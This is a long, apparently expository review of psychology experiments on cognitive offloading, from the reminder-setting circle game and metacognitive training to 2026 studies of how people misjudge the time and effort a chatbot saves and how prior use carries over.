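Sachdeva and Gilbert proposed in 2020 that people were also avoiding mental effort, and they tested this by paying players for performance. They reasoned that payment would make no difference if false beliefs were the only problem, because players would already be choosing what they thought was best. If players were also avoiding effort, payment should make some of them willing to remember more. Payment reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

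Their argument assumes that pay affects only people's willingness to make an effort. Pay might also lead people to keep better track of how much they are remembering, or to do the arithmetic more carefully. Either change would reduce the bias even if they didn't dislike effort.

Engeler and Gilbert tested whether correcting people's beliefs about their accuracy would remove the reminder bias. Their 116 participants played nine forced rounds before making any choices. Half were trained by predicting their accuracy before each round and then seeing their prediction, their result and whether they had been over- or underconfident. Untrained participants underestimated their unaided accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average, and trained ones by less than one. But the reminder bias was no smaller in the trained group, at 1.64 points compared with 1.16 in the untrained group.

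Engeler and Gilbert suggest that effort may be the reason, since everyone received $7.50 however well they played. They also mention other possibilities, including a preference for steady results, a wish not to look stupid, and trouble with the arithmetic. Poor arithmetic seems the least likely, because it wouldn't obviously push people towards reminders rather than away from them. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from training. With 58 people in each group and widely varying scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about half a point to an increase of about one and a half points.

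### Training people to judge their memory

Ceri Ngai and Sam Gilbert tried the training again in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, with two main changes. They paid a £1 bonus to the half of participants who scored highest, which rewarded good choices rather than the use of either method. They also used a shorter version of the game, which they hoped would measure the bias more sensitively. Each round had 15 circles, five of them special, and players chose a method before each of the 16 rounds. The program overruled some of these choices to measure accuracy with both methods.

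In the first experiment, 164 people played five practice rounds from memory. Half of them predicted their accuracy before each round and received the same kind of feedback as before. When the main game began, this trained group underestimated its accuracy by 11 percentage points and the untrained group by 18. The average reminder bias was 0.81 with training and 1.60 without. By the end of the game, both groups underestimated themselves by about six points, so the untrained players had apparently learned much the same thing by playing.

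The second experiment divided 416 people into four equal groups to find out which part of the training mattered.

| Practice rounds | Reminder bias | Average distance from the optimal point |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 0.79 | 2.42 |
| With predictions | 0.71 | 2.29 |
| With predictions and results | 0.38 | 1.86 |
| With predictions, results and a statement of over- or underconfidence | 1.13 | 1.99 |

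The last two columns differ because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average bias. If one player switches two points too early and another switches two points too late, their average bias is zero, although each is two points from the best choice.

Ngai and Gilbert had predicted that the reminder bias would fall as they added parts of the training. It didn't, and the group with the full training had the largest bias. The average distance from the optimal point did fall. Asking for predictions made no significant difference by itself, but showing people their results did. Telling them that they had been over- or underconfident added nothing, which makes sense, since anyone who predicted 40% and scored 60% can already see that they were underconfident.

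Ngai and Gilbert conclude that the training helps by raising some people's confidence and lowering other people's. This is plausible, particularly because the untrained group in the second experiment had only about half the bias of the untrained group in the first, so there was less shared error to correct. But they hadn't planned the analysis of distances in advance for either experiment, and in the second the overall difference between the four groups fell just short of statistical significance. The effect was also modest, with full training reducing the distance by 17% in the first experiment and 18% in the second.

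Some of the remaining distance is probably measurement error. Each player's unaided accuracy comes from only 20 special circles, so luck alone would typically shift the calculated optimal point by about one point up or down. Ngai and Gilbert also excluded the most erratic players, 36 of the 506 people they tested for the second experiment, because these players tended to choose reminders less often when reminders were worth more. Excluding them is sensible when measuring a bias, but it makes people in general look more responsive to rewards than they are.

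The published averages allow a rough check of how much people's beliefs explain their choices. Replacing a group's accuracy with its confidence in the formula gives the point at which its members should switch if their beliefs were correct.

| Group | Optimal point | Point implied by confidence | Actual point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engeler and Gilbert, untrained | 5.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Engeler and Gilbert, trained | 5.9 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
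| Ngai and Gilbert, first experiment, untrained | 6.7 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Ngai and Gilbert, first experiment, trained | 7.1 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

In three of these groups, people switched close to where their confidence implied they should. All four groups in Ngai and Gilbert's second experiment did too, to within about half a point. On average, then, these people chose roughly as the cost-benefit model predicts from their beliefs, and there is little sign that they gave up further points to avoid effort.

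Engeler and Gilbert's trained group is the exception, and effort doesn't explain it very well. The untrained group received the same flat pay and could avoid the same effort, yet its choices matched its beliefs. The two groups switched at almost the same point despite very different levels of confidence. Perhaps the training changed what people said about their memory more than it changed whatever guided their choices.

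This calculation is rough. It uses group averages, which hide large differences between individuals. It also assumes that people knew how well they would do with reminders, because Ngai and Gilbert didn't ask them what they expected.

It is also unclear whether such training would help outside the game. Ngai and Gilbert trained people on a task immediately before testing them on it, and gave them results within seconds. In everyday life, someone may decide on Monday not to set a reminder and find out on Friday that they needed one. By then they may not remember how confident they were. When participants in the second experiment tried to recall their original confidence, they remembered it as closer to their actual score than it had been. Someone who misremembers a bad prediction as a fairly good one has less reason to change their mind.

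Performance on the circle game has some connection with everyday memory. In an earlier experiment described by Gilbert and colleagues, people could collect small bonuses by visiting a web page two, five and seven days later. Those who had done better on a simpler version of the game remembered to visit slightly more often, and scores on the game predicted this better than more traditional memory tests did.

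### Confidence apart from ability

Several of these studies report that underconfident people have a larger reminder bias. Ngai and Gilbert planned to calculate this correlation themselves, then realised that part of it may be an artefact because both measures depend on the same forced rounds. A player who does badly in those rounds by chance gets too low an accuracy score, which makes them look more overconfident and less biased towards reminders than they are. Luck could therefore produce the correlation even if confidence had no effect on choices. This problem affects the correlations of −0.31 in Engeler and Gilbert's untrained group and −0.2 in the study of 600 people.

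Ngai and Gilbert instead tested whether confidence helps predict a player's actual switching point when the analysis also includes their optimal one. It did in five of their six groups, where less confident people switched to reminders sooner. They found no relationship in the remaining group, the trained half of the first experiment.

Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, found a similar link among people who had not been told about reminders. Their 363 participants first played a simpler version of the game from memory, then one in which they could move circles beforehand. The researchers explained the reminder strategy to one group and left the other to discover it. To make moving the circles seem acceptable without giving the strategy away, they told everyone that the circles needed "charging" and had them practise dragging each one over a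 battery.

After a correction for accidental moves, the group that knew the strategy set reminders for 53% of the special circles and the other group for 39%. In both groups, less confident people set more reminders, even when the analysis accounted for how much they had remembered in the first part.

Such an adjustment can't fully separate confidence from ability, because a score from 30 special circles measures someone's memory only roughly, and their confidence may reflect aspects of it that the score misses. Sachdeva and Gilbert's later study, *Intention offloading Domain general versus task specific confidence signals*, adds that differences in confidence don't measure misjudgment alone, even when researchers adjust the difficulty so that everyone performs equally well.

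Other experiments avoid part of this problem. In one by Gilbert, confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.01) but still predicted how many reminders people set. In another, people's confidence in a separate visual task predicted their use of reminders. Boldt and Gilbert also describe a 2016 study by Dunn and Risko in which participants read tilted text and could tilt their heads to make it easier. They tilted their heads more in the condition that seemed harder to them, which wasn't necessarily the harder one.

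Confidence can also guide choices about individual items. In the first experiment of *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, Hu, Luo and Fleming asked 27 people to learn pairs of words and let them save up to half of each list on a computer. Participants saved 75% of the unrelated pairs and 15% of the related pairs, which are easier to remember. In the test, a right answer earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. On half of the questions, participants could give up three points for help, which showed them the first two letters of the answer if they had saved that pair.

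A right answer is worth 40 points more than a wrong one, so help is worth three points if it raises the chance of being right by more than 7.5 percentage points. Hu and colleagues estimated that the letters raised it by about 16 points for unrelated pairs and by up to 65 for related ones. Participants asked for help more often with unrelated pairs because they remembered those less well. But when they remembered two pairs equally poorly, they were more willing to ask about the related one, where the letters helped more. In later experiments, participants also rated their confidence, and these ratings predicted when they would ask for help.

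People don't always weigh each case this carefully. Most of Boldt and Gilbert's participants either set reminders nearly all the time or hardly ever did. The review by Gilbert and colleagues describes an experiment by Scarampi and Gilbert in which people had to use one method at first and could then choose. They tended to stay with the method they already knew. Someone's use of an aid may therefore depend on how they happened to start.

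People may also know when they need help and still not act on it. Redshaw and colleagues gave a similar game to children aged about 7 to 13. Those under nine understood that three items were harder to remember than one, but they were no more likely to set reminders for three. Older children set many more.

Adults may also fail to act on what they believe about their memory. In *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*, Grinschgl, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2020) gave 159 students three memory tests. They falsely told one group that they had done worse than about 79% of other students and another that they had done better than about 79%. A third group received no results. The students then copied patterns of coloured squares that they could see only by opening a window, much as in Gray and colleagues' block-copying experiments.

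The false results clearly affected how well the students expected to do, but not how they did the task. The group given bad results opened the window 5.4 times per pattern and the group given good results 5.1 times, which was not a significant difference. Both groups placed about 3.3 squares correctly after the first look.

Grinschgl and colleagues suggest that general beliefs about one's memory matter less than experience with the task itself. This would explain why confidence predicted choices in the circle games, where people usually rated themselves after some practice. It would also fit the 2020 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, where the feedback and practice concerned the same game. But the copying task differs in other ways too. It paid nothing for choosing well, and each look took so little effort that students may not have thought about their memory at all.

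The students' own accounts were misleading. Among those who named one strategy, 36 of the 47 with bad results said they had looked often instead of memorising, compared with 23 of the 51 with good results, although the two groups' behaviour had hardly differed. A survey that asks people how much they rely on an aid may therefore partly measure what they think of their own ability.

### Aids that can fail

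In the circle game, players get about 96% of the special circles right with reminders. They can also see why a reminder works, and if they put a circle in the wrong place, the mistake is their own. They mainly have to judge their own memory, whereas a chatbot user also has to judge the chatbot.

Suppose someone gets 60% of a set of questions right alone and 75% with a chatbot whose answers they accept. Under the same scoring rules, their optimal indifference point is 8. If they think the chatbot is always right, they will switch at 6 and use it too much, even though they judge their own ability correctly. As with estimates of time, mistakes about both options can cancel out. If they expect to get 48% right alone and 60% with the chatbot, both a fifth too low, they will still switch at 8. Engeler and Gilbert's untrained players underestimated themselves both with and without reminders, but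 by a much larger proportion without them.

The game also asks for one choice per round, covering all the special circles in it, so it can show whether people judge their average accuracy correctly but not whether they can identify the circles they would forget. Hu and colleagues' word-pair task comes closer to testing that ability, but its saved letters were always correct. Neither task required people to work out which of the aid's answers to distrust.

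*Offloading under cognitive load* (Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 experiment in which Weis and Wiese varied the reliability of the aid itself. Participants could rotate a shape mentally or turn a knob to rotate it on the screen. They used the knob less when it was less reliable, and also when they only believed that it was. False beliefs about an aid can therefore change how much people use it, just as false beliefs about themselves can. In a follow-up, participants used the knob more when told to aim for accuracy than when told to aim for speed.

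Wahn and colleagues gave people an aid that does the work itself, which is closer to delegation than a reminder is. Participants watched 19 identical objects move around a screen for 11 seconds and tried to track up to six targets. They did this first alone, and then with a computer program that tracked any targets they left to it. Each correct selection earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, and the person's and the program's points were added together.

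The program never made a mistake. The 26 participants in the first experiment had to find this out for themselves, and they tracked an average of 3.4 targets alone and 2.7 with the program. In the second experiment, another 26 people learned beforehand that the program was perfect, and they tracked an average of 3.4 targets alone and 2.2 with it. The difference between the experiments was not significant, but with so few participants, this is weak evidence about whether the information mattered.

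Tracking is tiring, and the program was better at it, so handing over all six targets seems to offer more points for less effort. Even people who knew this kept about two. They lost only about 2% of the possible points, because they tracked those two very accurately, but they did work they could have avoided. This is the reverse of the reminder bias, and a general dislike of mental effort can't explain it.

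Wahn and colleagues suggest that participants didn't want to sit idle, or felt they should do the task they had come to do. If so, the value of delegating depends partly on what the person can do with the time it frees. To test this, Wahn and colleagues planned another experiment in which people who handed over the tracking could work on something else.

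## Experiments that compare expected and actual savings from a chatbot

A chatbot user has to guess how long it will take to write a request and deal with the reply, whereas setting a reminder in the circle game is so quick that players hardly need to estimate the time. Two experiments from 2026 tested how accurate guesses about chatbots are. In both, some people predicted how much time and effort short tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and others did the tasks.

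Yu and colleagues ran the smaller of the two experiments, with 1,237 participants and a chatbot that took an average of 2.89 seconds to reply. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger one, with 1,601 participants, alongside two studies of how often people choose to use a chatbot. In both experiments, people overestimated how much time the chatbot would save, which the researchers call the speedup illusion. In the larger one, people also overestimated how much mental effort it would save, which the researchers call the offloading illusion.

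The two experiments probably don't share any data, though the researchers don't say. The numbers of participants and some of the tasks differ. People in the smaller experiment summarised a satirical article about airline rules, while people in the larger one summarised short stories about a woman packing for a journey and a town with an unreliable clock. The larger experiment therefore looks like a repeat with new data and revised tasks, which makes the shared findings more credible. No other group appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment.

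### The tasks and the two groups

The larger experiment used 24 tasks, an easy and a hard version of each of 12 types. The researchers based the tasks on a published four-category classification of how people use AI.

| Category | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Name one Olympic medallist | Name five Olympic medallists |
| Processing information | Summarise a 50-word story in one sentence | Summarise a 200-word story in one sentence |
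| Following a procedure | Add 27 and 56 | Add seven numbers |
| Writing | Review a water bottle in one sentence | Review it in five sentences, with pros, cons and a comparison |

Even the hard versions of the tasks take less than five minutes without help. Most people can do some of the easy ones without thinking, such as naming the colour that white and black make.

In the larger experiment, 600 people read each task, said how they would prefer to do it, and then predicted how much time and effort it would take them alone and with help. The researchers randomly chose, for each person, whether the help would be an AI model or another participant, whom they described as highly intelligent.

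The researchers randomly assigned another group of 1,001 people to do four tasks each, either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window on the same page. People in the chatbot group had to send it at least one message per task, even if they already knew the answer. A hidden timer recorded how long each task took. About 84 people did each task alone, and about 84 did it with the chatbot. Of the 1,001 people, 307 were also in the earlier group, so the experiment involved about 1,294 different people.

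Separate groups made the predictions and did the tasks, because someone who has just thought about how long a task will take has already started on it and would probably finish it faster. The drawback is that the experiment can compare only the groups' averages.

### Two different mistakes

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99 s | 93.7 s |
| Time with the chatbot | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
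| Time saved | 55.7 s | 7.5 s |
| Effort alone (1 to 7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with the chatbot (1 to 7) | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People expected the chatbot to save them nearly a minute per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds. Even that saving may be due to chance, since a separate test of the people who did the tasks found no significant difference in time.

Participants overestimated the time the chatbot would save by 48 seconds, and about 43 of those seconds came from misjudging how long the tasks would take with the chatbot. The tasks took twice as long with it as they expected. They predicted their time without the chatbot to within about five seconds.

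Participants overestimated how much effort the chatbot would save because they expected the tasks to feel harder alone than they did. They predicted the effort of using the chatbot almost exactly. Someone could therefore correct their beliefs about how long chatbots take and still overestimate how much effort one would save.

In the cost-benefit model, errors in estimating the two options can cancel out, but here both errors made the chatbot look better than it is. Still, across all 24 tasks, the chatbot took slightly less time on average and clearly less effort, so the errors don't mean that people should have worked alone. Someone who predicted the savings accurately would usually have made the same choice as someone who expected to save a minute.

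### Where the time goes

Yu and colleagues divided the time with the chatbot into asking, which took 48.7 seconds, and dealing with the reply, which took 37.6 seconds. These add up to almost exactly the total, so one of them must include the short wait for the reply. Asking alone took longer than people had expected the whole exchange to take.

The 48.7 seconds presumably include reading the task, which people working alone also had to do, but writing the request accounts for much of the time. Participants pasted in the instructions word for word for 41% of their requests, and those tasks took 66.2 seconds, compared with 102 seconds for the others. Participants chose whether to paste or write, so some of this difference may reflect the kind of person or task involved. Pasting does save typing, but people who pasted didn't report significantly less effort than people who wrote their own requests.

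Some participants had done most of the work before they asked. In the Olympic task, one person asked whether the gymnast Simone Biles was a medallist, so they already had a good answer. In the task with seven numbers, one participant sent three separate sums and did the additions in between without help. Another person in the Olympic task wanted the name of a diver but could only say "I think he had brown hair." Someone else asked about a speed skater at the 2026 Winter Olympics, which took place almost two years after OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the model is unlikely to have known about those Games.

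The chatbot's replies could also create work. In the smaller experiment, it answered one participant in formal logic, using letters to stand for statements such as "There is water in the pot." The participant replied that this was "getting a bit abstruse" and asked for a simpler version. In the larger experiment, someone who wanted a one-sentence review of a water bottle had to send two more messages insisting on a single sentence. Such cases were unusual, since more than 81% of exchanges consisted of one request and one reply, but they are hard to foresee when deciding whether to delegate.

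These examples also show why it is hard to shorten the time people spend with a chatbot by improving the model. A faster model could save at most the roughly three seconds of waiting. A better model might need fewer follow-up messages, but most people sent none. To save much more time, a tool would have to reduce the time users spend asking or reading, for instance by getting the task directly from the user's screen.

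### Easy and hard tasks

On the easy versions, people took ten seconds longer with the chatbot (70.2 seconds) than without it (60.2 seconds). The averages for all tasks imply that the chatbot saved about 25 seconds on the hard versions. In the smaller experiment, it saved 26 seconds on hard tasks.

This pattern makes sense if asking takes about the same time for any task. A request for five synonyms takes about as long to write as a request for one, but thinking of five takes much longer. From the easy versions to the hard ones, the average time rises from about 60 seconds to 127 when people work alone, but only from about 70 to 102 with the chatbot. If both times rise steadily in between, a task that takes about 80 seconds alone would take roughly as long with the chatbot.

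That figure is only an average for these tasks, and the kind of task matters as well as its length. The chatbot saved a significant amount of time on six tasks.

| Task | Time saved with the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Five-sentence product review | 89 s |
| Rewriting a longer text | 81 s |
| Five other words for "enjoy" | 57 s |
| Summarising a 200-word story | 37 s |
| Adding seven numbers | 31 s |
| Summarising a 50-word story | 23 s |

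The chatbot slowed people down significantly on five tasks. The losses included 41 seconds on naming the colour that six paints make, 35 on mixing white and black, 31 on naming one medallist, and 22 on the hard version of the trolley problem, in which people had to decide who should die and justify the decision. On the remaining 13 tasks, the difference was too small to be sure of. With only about 84 people per task in each group, the experiment could easily have missed real differences of about ten seconds.

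Most of the tasks where the chatbot helped require a lot of writing or several steps. All but one of the tasks where it slowed people down have short answers, which people can give faster than they can ask the chatbot. The exception is the trolley problem, where the user has to read a long scenario and form a view even if the chatbot writes the justification.

A user who can tell which tasks the chatbot speeds up can save more time than the averages suggest. Someone who did each of the 24 tasks once, using the chatbot only for the six in the table, would save an average of about 13 seconds per task compared with always working alone. Always using the chatbot would save 7.5 seconds per task. The 13-second figure is too optimistic because it relies on choosing the six tasks after seeing the results.

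It is less clear whether the speedup illusion is larger on easy tasks, where Yu and colleagues call it "particularly severe". They found that people underestimated the time they would take with the chatbot by 39 seconds on easy tasks and 47 on hard ones, and that they underestimated it in all four categories. But the statistical model behind these comparisons assumes that people's error about the saving is the same for every task, and only lets their general tendency to predict too much or too little time vary. It therefore gives an error about the saving of about 48 seconds for easy and hard tasks alike, and for every category. Easy tasks were worse in another sense, because people expected to save time on average but took longer with the chatbot on these tasks.

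The same analysis also weakens the finding that people know how long a task takes them to do themselves. They overestimated their own time by about 22 seconds on writing tasks and by about 10 seconds on finding information. The model's other estimates imply that they underestimated it by about 17 seconds on processing information. These errors largely cancelled out in the average, much as opposite errors did in the average reminder bias.

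### What the effort ratings measure

The researchers measured effort with a version of the NASA-TLX, a 1988 questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. Participants rated five things from 1 ("very low") to 7 ("very high"): how mentally demanding the task was, how rushed they felt, how successful they were, how hard they had to work, and how insecure, irritated or stressed they were. The original questionnaire also covers physical demand. The researchers reversed the success rating and averaged the five ratings.

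An average of this kind measures more than mental effort, so someone who finds a sum just as hard with a chatbot but feels surer of the answer will get a lower score. In the larger experiment, the chatbot reduced the ratings for mental demand and hard work by nearly a point each, and the other three by 0.3 to 0.4. The average saving of about 0.6 therefore understates how much easier people found the thinking.

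The average ratings of predicted and actual effort with the chatbot were almost the same, at 1.76 and 1.74, but only because errors in the separate ratings cancelled out. People slightly underestimated how mentally demanding the chatbot would be to use, by 0.18 points, and how hard they would have to work, by 0.13. They also felt more successful and less stressed than they had predicted, by about 0.2 points each.

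These differences are small on a seven-point scale, and the averages are all near the bottom of it. The tasks were undemanding, so there was little effort to save. The chatbot still reduced the average rating significantly on 17 of the 24 tasks in the larger experiment. In the smaller one, it did so on 15 tasks, while the time differed significantly on only three.

Yu and colleagues didn't measure how much extra time people would accept to save a point of effort on the scale, so their experiments can't establish whether the effort saved on an easy task makes up for the ten extra seconds. For the same reason, the experiments can show that people's forecasts were wrong but not how often the forecasts would have led to a bad choice.

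### Help from an imagined person

To check whether people expect any kind of help to save time, the researchers compared predictions about AI with predictions about help from an intelligent person. People expected AI to save them about 56 seconds and reduce the effort by 0.9 points. They expected the person to save them only about 11 seconds, from 94 to 83.2, and reduce the effort by 0.12 points.

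The comparison with human help also addresses a possible flaw in the design. Everyone who made predictions gave one estimate for working alone and another for working with help, and may have felt that the two should differ. People who did the tasks worked in only one way. If asking for both estimates had created the large saving expected from the chatbot, it should have created one for human help as well.

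The experiment shows that people expect far more from AI than from a person. Yu and colleagues describe the speedup illusion as "unique to AI assistance", but the experiment doesn't show this, because nobody did the tasks with a human helper. Asking a stranger for another word for "enjoy" and waiting for an answer might easily take two minutes, in which case people would have been too optimistic about human help as well.

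A calculator or a search engine would have been a more revealing comparison. People have decades of experience with both, and both require the same kind of small steps as a chatbot. If people also underestimated how long it takes to open a calculator and type in seven numbers, the illusion would have more to do with tools in general than with AI.

### Possible causes

Discussing the smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time. Pasting in a question and reading the reply takes little effort, so it doesn't seem to take long.

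The larger experiment gives this idea some support. Half of the people who made predictions estimated effort before time, and the other half estimated time first. Those who estimated effort first expected to take about nine seconds longer on their own, which suggests that thinking about how hard a task is makes it seem longer. People who said they dislike thinking also expected help to save more time. But both effects are small compared with an error of 48 seconds. The order of the questions also did not significantly change the predicted time with help, which accounted for most of the error.

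In the later paper, Yu and colleagues propose that people have no vivid picture of doing a task with a chatbot. They cite research linking vivid mental images to longer time estimates, so a vague image should lead to a shorter estimate. This explanation fits the results better, because people estimated accurately for the familiar way of working but not for the newer one. It would also explain how they could predict a total time shorter than the time needed to ask the chatbot, since someone who pictures only the answer appearing leaves out the typing and the reading.

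The explanation assumes that people are inexperienced with chatbots, which is becoming less plausible as more people use them daily. In one of the companion studies, a little practice with the chatbot also failed to correct people's beliefs about time. A direct test would be to have people predict the time for asking, waiting and reading separately. If the three predictions added up to about 86 seconds, the missing picture would be a good explanation. If they still added up to 43 seconds, people would have to be misjudging the steps themselves.

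Yu and colleagues explain the error about effort by people's well-known tendency to adapt, which often makes something unpleasant feel less bad than they expected once they have started. If this is right, the offloading illusion has little to do with AI and should appear with any aid that spares people some work. The human-help condition can't test this because nobody rated the actual effort of working with a person.

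### What the experiments leave out

The tasks were very short, and asking the chatbot takes up a smaller share of the time on longer tasks. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that changes app designs in response to written requests. They randomly assigned 50 designers and 50 product managers to edit a social media app with or without the tool. Among participants who finished, those with the tool were about 20% faster. This comparison could mislead if the tool affected who finished. Stewart and colleagues work for Figma, which makes the tool.

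That trial also shows that a task can be easy for one person and hard for another. The product managers saved time on the simpler edits, whereas the designers saved time only on the most complex one. A designer can probably add an item to a menu faster than they can describe it, while a manager who rarely edits designs can't. The 80-second balance point in Yu and colleagues' experiment also refers to how long a task takes a particular person, and the same sum can take one person less than 80 seconds and another person more.

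The setting probably affected the times too. Participants had the chatbot on the same page as the task, whereas at work they might have to open another program and give it some background. This difference favored the chatbot. But everyone in the chatbot group had to send it a message, which added time to tasks that most people would simply have answered themselves. The participants were also paid online volunteers who gained little from a good answer, and Yu and colleagues note that people with more at stake might work differently. Someone writing a thank-you message to a real guest would probably spend longer writing their own draft and checking the chatbot's.

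Before comparing the times, the researchers removed wrong and poor answers, which made up 4.74% of the answers from people working alone and 2.32% of those from people with the chatbot. This makes the times easier to compare, since quick wrong answers don't count as time saved, but the comparison then leaves out that the chatbot group gave bad answers about half as often.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that a figure for time saved means little unless it is reported with the number of errors that get through. Lijo proposes reporting the loss per error at which the choice reverses. When a tool is slower but more accurate, this is the extra time divided by the reduction in the error rate. On the easy tasks, the chatbot took ten seconds longer. If it also reduced bad answers by 2.42 percentage points, the choice reverses at a loss of 10 ÷ 0.0242, or about 413 seconds, per bad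 answer. Someone who would lose more than seven minutes to a bad answer would be better off using the chatbot even for these tasks, before counting any effort saved.

This calculation applies the rates for all 24 tasks to the easy ones, where people working alone probably made fewer mistakes. If so, the chatbot could prevent fewer errors, and an error would need to have worse consequences to justify using it. The discarded answers also include careless ones, not just wrong ones. But across the full set of tasks, the chatbot saved a little time, clearly reduced effort and clearly improved accuracy, so people were right to expect it to help but misjudged how much.

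The average saving also doesn't show how many people the chatbot helped. Suppose two people would take 60 and 120 seconds alone, and that with the chatbot one of them would take 50 and the other 110. If the person who is faster alone is also faster with the chatbot, both save ten seconds. Otherwise, that person loses 50 seconds and the other saves 70. The average saving is ten seconds in both cases, so they can't be distinguished in an experiment where each person works only with or only without the chatbot. Using data from a trial of software developers, Lijo shows that AI could have sped up anywhere between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

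The same problem affects the predictions. If half of the group expected to take 50 seconds alone and the other half 148, the average would still be 99, close to the true figure, even though hardly anyone had predicted well. Comparing each person's forecast with their own result would show how well individuals predicted, but collecting both is difficult because making a forecast gives people a head start on the task. Researchers could avoid this by having people predict their times for one set of tasks and then do a different set of similar difficulty.

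## Experiments in which people choose whether to use a chatbot

People can overestimate what a chatbot saves them and still use it at the right times, so testing the cost-benefit model also requires observing what they choose. Yu and colleagues ran two studies of these choices alongside their larger forecasting experiment, using the same short tasks. In the first, 498 people each did four tasks and could use or ignore GPT-4o, which was available in a chat window below the answer box. The researchers compared these people's choices with the preferences of people in the forecasting experiment, who had read the tasks and said whether they would rather do each one alone or with an AI model.

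| Tasks | Said they would prefer to use AI | Used the chatbot when free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 38% |
| Hard | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

More than a fifth of people used the chatbot to work out which day comes two days after Monday. The share who used it to add 27 and 56 was an estimated 23 percentage points higher than the share who had said they would, and for mixing white and black the gap was 35 points. The gap was significant on eight of the 12 easy tasks but on only three of the 12 hard ones. Of the easy tasks that Yu and colleagues single out, people used the chatbot most for finding another word for "enjoy", at 54%. Yu and colleagues write that almost nobody had said they would use AI for this, but their estimated gap of 32 points implies that about a fifth had.

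Yu and colleagues conclude that people don't realise how much they use AI on simple tasks. The data don't quite support this, because no participant made a prediction about their own behaviour. One group said what they would prefer, and a different group made the choices. Someone might prefer to add 27 and 56 in their head and still type the sum into a chatbot that is already open. People may also be reluctant to admit that they would use AI for something so easy.

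The definition of use is also broad, since a single message to the chatbot counted. Some people were checking an answer they already had, or were curious about what the chatbot would write. Someone who does a sum and then checks it with a chatbot has done extra work rather than delegated the sum. The 38% is therefore an upper limit on how often people delegated the easy tasks.

People also differed widely in how often they used the chatbot. In the first study, 17.5% used it for all four tasks and 20.7% never did. If everyone had been equally likely to use it on each task, those figures would have been about 5% and 8%. Many people therefore seem to have followed a general policy instead of judging each task separately. People with a more favourable attitude to AI used the chatbot more, but people who enjoy thinking didn't use it significantly less.

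Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, offered 238 people a similar choice on harder material, seven reasoning problems that each had a tempting wrong answer. A separate group without a chatbot got only 46% right. People offered the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems, close to the rate on Yu and colleagues' hard tasks. In this experiment, people who enjoy thinking did use the chatbot less, perhaps because these problems are more enjoyable to think about than sums such as 27 + 56.

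### Carryover from one task to the next

In their other study of this choice, Yu and colleagues tested whether using a chatbot makes people more likely to use it again. They randomly assigned 592 people to five groups. Four groups began with two tasks, either easy or hard, which they had to do either alone or with the chatbot. The fifth group filled in a personality questionnaire instead. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot.

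People who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. The questionnaire group used the chatbot about as often as people who had started alone, so the two early tasks with the chatbot raised later use, while the two tasks without it did not lower it. The effect was about as strong on the second of the later tasks as on the first.

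This carryover may account for part of the gap in the first study. Participants did a mixture of easy and hard tasks, so someone who sensibly used the chatbot to write a long product review may have kept using it for an arithmetic problem. Carryover could not have affected the people who only stated a preference, because they had no chatbot to use.

In a paper published online in 2016, Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin had already found a similar pattern with search engines. One group of participants answered hard trivia questions from memory, and another answered them with Google. Both groups then answered easier questions by whichever method they liked. Those who had started with Google were more likely to use it for the easier questions. *Cognitive Offloading*, a Neuroscience News article that shares its title with Risko and Gilbert's paper, reports that 30% of them didn't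 try to answer a single easy question from memory. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are* (2016), the effect persisted when using Google meant getting off a sofa and searching on an old, slow iPod.

Carryover could come from learning or from habit. Someone who has just used a chatbot knows more about what it can do and how to ask, which is a good reason to use it again. But if learning explained the carryover, people who had used the chatbot on hard tasks should have been more willing to continue than people who had used it on easy ones, because on average it saves time on the hard tasks and adds time to the easy ones. Instead, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

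People might instead learn that the chatbot takes little effort. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* describes a way to test this kind of explanation, using an experiment where people could write down letters they had to remember. The researchers asked participants how often they expected to write the letters down and how much effort it would take. If people who had practised writing them down expected to do it more often but didn't expect it to be easier, that would point to habit. The results of Yu and colleagues' study fit this pattern. People who had started with the chatbot used it more, but they weren't significantly more likely to say the tasks took more effort without it.

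The groups did differ in their beliefs about time. People who had started with the chatbot agreed less that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues interpret this as the speedup illusion getting worse with use. However, they asked the question after the final task, when this group had also just used the chatbot more often, so some people may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Participants in general agreed that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, which matches the measured times.

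Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which using AI distorts people's beliefs about it, and these beliefs lead to more use. Their study covers only the first round of such a loop, because it ended after two choices in one session. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2017) followed people for longer in *Short-term Internet search using makes people rely on search engines*. They gave participants six days of practice searching the web, tested them before and after, and concluded that practice made people rely more on search engines when they met unfamiliar questions. Only 31 of the 40 participants finished. The test also differed from choosing a method in everyday life, because it presented unfamiliar questions in a brain scanner to provoke an urge to search.

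Even if carryover is just habit, it isn't necessarily a bad policy. On an easy task, the chatbot takes only about ten seconds longer on average, so a person with two small tasks loses little time by sticking with the same method.

### Whether choosing the chatbot is a mistake

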